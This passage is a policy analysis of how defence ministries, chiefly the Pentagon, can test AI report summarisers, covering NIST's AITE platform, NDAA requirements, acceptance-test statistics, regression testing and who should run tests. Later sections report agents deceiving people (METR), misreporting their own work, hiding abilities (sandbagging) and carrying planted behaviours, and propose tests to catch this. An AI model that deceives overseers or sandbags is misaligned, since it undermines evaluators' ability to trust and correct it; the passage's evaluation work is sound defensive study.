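The Pentagon's manual on operational testing already requires independent test data. But the services label and store their data differently, according to a US Navy officer's study of how they buy AI, *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), so a test team that receives a model from another service may have to reformat its own data before it can start. For example, if one service grades a source's reliability with letters and another uses words, the same test of whether a model's summary shows the grade correctly will not work for both.

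A neutral body can hold the data instead. In July 2026 NIST (2026) launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform that tests models on data it does not release. The owner of a dataset submits it with a task, and developers submit their models. NIST runs the tests and publishes each model's scores with uncertainty estimates. The owner learns how leading models perform on its data without letting developers train on it.

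AITE is at an early stage. According to its road map (NIST, 2026), the programme began with results from a single model on three tests, which cover images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks, but has not set dates for the programme's four phases. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warn readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, so a good score on genomics images does not show that a model can summarise text reliably.

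The platform is also unsuitable for secret reports. NIST protects what it receives as controlled unclassified information, a US category for material that is sensitive but not secret, and it publishes the results. A ministry could copy the arrangement on a classified network, with a government laboratory replacing NIST, but it would still have to write the tests. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a draft guide for organisations that design their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method that combines several test "events" into one assessment. For the summariser, these events might be a test on a batch of old reports, an attack with planted instructions and a trial with analysts.

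### What Congress has required

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) orders the Pentagon to build a common way of assessing AI models and creates a team from across the department under the head of its AI office.

| Deadline | What the Pentagon must do by then |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Name the organisations that will lead on particular uses of AI |
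| 1 June 2027 | Finish the assessment framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess every major AI system with it |

The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, documentation requirements and time periods for validating models. The team must also set the level of assessment according to the risk of each use. The framework must let the Pentagon rely on assessments by other agencies, so a CAISI test could count towards its requirements.

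The duty to assess applies only to "major" systems, which must have at least 500 users in the department each year and be part of, or materially affect, an important information system. A summariser on trial with twenty analysts would not qualify, although their reports might reach a commander. Timing is also a problem, because the framework is due almost 17 months after the Pentagon's January 2026 order to field new models within 30 days of release. The department has since announced a Super Intelligence Office that supports Maven, according to Soldier Systems Daily (2026), but it is unclear whether this office will take over the assessment work.

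The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534 ("Digital sandbox environments for artificial intelligence")* (2025) creates a task force on closed environments where staff can experiment with AI. According to Lawfare, the act also directs intelligence agencies to track how well their AI systems work and to set risk-based testing standards for common uses. Summarising reports would be an obvious candidate for such a standard.

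In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed measures for the next defence authorization act. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and allow regional test centres. It would also require the Pentagon to update its policy on AI that influences the use of force, including rules for quickly revalidating such systems. Another section would create a framework for deploying models faster.

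### An acceptance test for one failure in 1,000

Suppose the ministry will accept the summariser only if it invents a cargo in fewer than one in 1,000 runs, where a run is one report and one summary. A safeguard at safety integrity level 3 has the same limit, so the ministry again needs 2,995 independent runs without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that the summariser meets the limit (0.999²⁹⁹⁵ ≈ 0.05).

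This rule rejects bad models quickly. A model that fails on average once in 100 runs has a 95% chance of failing within the first 299, at which point the ministry can stop testing. But the rule can also reject good models. A model that fails on average once in 10,000 runs is ten times better than the ministry requires, yet it still has a 26% chance of rejection. The ministry can reduce this risk by running a longer test and allowing one or two failures.

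| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance that a model failing once in 10,000 runs passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% |
| 1 | About 4,740 | 92% |
| 2 | About 6,290 | 97% |

The ministry must choose a row before it starts testing. If it plans for no failures, sees one and then extends the test, a bad model gets a second chance to pass, and the ministry can no longer claim 95% confidence.

The runs must also be independent. A ministry with only 300 suitable reports might run each one ten times to reach 3,000. But if the model always invents a cargo for certain reports and never for others, the repeats add nothing, and the ministry has the equivalent of 300 runs. That supports only a claim of one failure in 100. The reports should be a random sample of those that analysts will give the summariser, including the poor scans.

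Somebody then has to check the 2,995 summaries, which at ten minutes each takes about 500 hours, or more than 12 weeks for one analyst. Checkers also miss some errors. If they notice only 90% of invented cargoes, the ministry needs about 3,330 runs to support the same claim. It can measure how many errors checkers catch by secretly including some summaries with known errors.

### When the supplier changes the model every month

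The result applies only to the version the ministry tested. If the supplier replaces the model every month and the ministry repeats the full test each time, the ministry would have to check almost 36,000 summaries a year, enough to keep about three analysts busy full-time. Each test would also take up part of the month for which its result is valid.

The ministry might instead run 250 reports a month and add up the results at the end of the year. Twelve months without a failure would give it 3,000 successful runs, but those runs would support a claim only about the average failure rate of 12 versions. One version could have been much worse than the rest. A version that fails on average once in 200 runs has a 29% chance of completing 250 without a failure, and analysts might use it for a month before anyone noticed.

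A regression test saves much of this work. It checks whether a new version has lost something that the old version did well. The ministry gives the new version the same 2,995 reports, and software compares each new summary with the one analysts already approved. If a summary names the same ships, cargoes and dates with the same hedges, the earlier approval still holds. If 90% of the summaries match, the analysts have about 300 left to check, which takes 50 hours instead of 500.

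The number of runs has not changed, but running a model costs little compared with an analyst's time. The method depends on the comparison software, which might treat "the unit has moved" as a match for "the unit has probably moved". The ministry should test the software on pairs of summaries with small planted differences. It should also replace perhaps a tenth of the reports each month, in case the supplier has learned what is in the set. Checking the new reports in full adds another 50 hours.

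Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, studied harnesses, the software used to run machine-learning tests. They found that only 8.8% could raise an alert when a new version did worse, and only 22.8% could calculate the uncertainty of a score. A ministry that downloads an open harness will probably have to add both features.

Some evidence remains valid without retesting when the model changes. Ordinary software that blocks an agent from sending files outside the network works the same way whichever model the agent uses, as long as nobody has changed the software. The ministry can also reuse the test set and scoring rules. But an agent that builds up memories in service can change without an update, so the ministry has to repeat some tests on a schedule as well as after each release.

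### Whether the Pentagon has enough testers

The Pentagon has been cutting test staff while it buys more AI. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, roughly half its previous size. The armed services run most trials themselves, but this office reviews their plans and reports to Congress on the results. It also wrote the test manual, which still needs a version for generative AI.

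In his January 2026 memorandum, which Courtney quotes, Hegseth declared that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also made the 30-day limit for new models a main criterion for choosing suppliers. Courtney notes that the services routinely take three to six months or longer just to authorise software for their networks. The board that can waive requirements deals with such delays case by case, but waiving a test still leaves the buyer without the evidence it would have produced.

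The services also duplicate each other's work. Each service's test authority decides for itself what counts as enough evidence, including how many runs a test needs. In Courtney's example, the Air Force certifies an AI tool that predicts when aircraft engines need maintenance, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ships' turbines. The Navy would start its evaluation from scratch and would not even have to read the Air Force's results. Turbines need their own tests, but a common standard would let the Navy reuse the parts of the Air Force's evaluation that still apply.

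War on the Rocks argues that the Pentagon has not added evaluation staff or infrastructure to match the growth from one to eight AI suppliers on its most secret networks. The White House's memorandum of June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars but did not name an office to do the work or fund it. The Pentagon also missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects. Those demonstrations could have shown whether the new systems worked in near-operational conditions.

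Deploying a new model quickly can improve safety, since it may fix faults in the old one. But skipping tests can slow adoption. The War on the Rocks commentary warns that operators lose trust in a model and avoid using it when nobody has worked out how it fails. A 30-day limit would allow time for the regression test, which takes about 100 hours of checking, but not for a first acceptance test unless the ministry had several analysts to spare.

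### Who could run the tests

A ministry with few specialists can bring in outsiders, and each kind brings a different weakness.

| Tester | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Knows the mission and can use secret data | Has few specialists, and its superiors may want the product quickly |
| Federally funded research centre | Has cleared engineers and no AI product to sell | Depends on government agencies for its money |
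| Government AI institute | Knows frontier models and often has developers' cooperation | Knows less about military work and may not be free to share its findings |
| Commercial tester | Can supply people and software quickly | May also sell AI or work for the developer |

Finding a commercial tester is easier than avoiding conflicts of interest. In 2022 the Pentagon's AI centre signed AI testing agreements with 79 companies, each worth up to $15 million, according to JAIC. Scale AI's *Scale for National Security & Homeland Defense* advertises both AI agents for military planning and analysis and a service that tests and certifies AI. Such a company could be judging its own agent or a competitor's. The ministry can reduce this risk by barring the tester from supplying the system under test and having someone else regrade a sample of the runs.

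For the summariser, the ministry's own staff should choose the hazards, the pass mark and the reports, since outsiders know too little about the analysts' work. A research centre or an AI institute could design the statistics and attack the agent. A company could maintain the test harness. Whoever runs the tests, the ministry needs at least a few people who can read the results critically. Without them, it would have to trust the tester as it previously trusted the developer.

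The British government's 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance named three obstacles: the uneven quality of assurers, a shortage of skills and limited access to information about systems. All three also apply to the Ministry of Defence. Its directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, still leaves its teams to find evidence about models that outside companies built. If the ministry borrowed staff from the UK AI Security Institute to test the summariser, the ministry itself would have to supply the reports and the analysts.

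### Tests for deceptive behaviour

Apollo Research, which sells tests for deceptive behaviour, has proposed adding such tests to the stages of testing that defence organisations already use. It would gain if ministries agreed, but the proposal still makes sense. METR found that agents from four developers deceived people on hard tasks, and an acceptance test that counts invented cargoes might not reveal this.

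During development, testers could give the archive agent a job it cannot finish, such as summarising a report that is missing from the archive, and check whether it reports this. In operational trials, they could repeat the test during an exercise, when the officer is in a hurry and the agent has real tools. Once the agent is in service, staff could compare a sample of its claims about its own work with the logs. If it claims to have read twelve reports but opened only nine according to the log, the ministry has found a serious fault without access to the model's reasoning. A clean result would be weaker evidence, since the agent may have recognised the test.

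### Open-weight models

A ministry that downloads an open-weight model gets white-box access without negotiating for it. Its staff can run the model on a secret network and examine its activations there. They can also train a copy on a few correct answers to see whether the model was hiding any ability, which was the method that worked best in the UK institute's sandbagging game. The ministry can keep the same version for as long as it likes, so one acceptance test might last for years if the reports and the analysts' work do not change much.

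The weights do not, however, show what data the developer used for training, and white-box tools did not beat the best black-box tools at finding planted behaviours in AuditBench. The leading closed models also did consistently better than open ones on WARBENCH's military scenarios, so a ministry may have to choose between a better model that it can test only from outside and a weaker one that it can examine fully.

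US buyers have fewer models to choose from. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* explains that the act bars the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek or from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The defence secretary can grant waivers for research and evaluation, so American testers could still use a Chinese model to set a baseline or practise their methods. Other countries can set their own rules. A ministry buying a summariser could run the acceptance test on an open model and a closed one, using the same reports. If both passed, it would have good reason to choose the open one, because it could keep the version it had tested.
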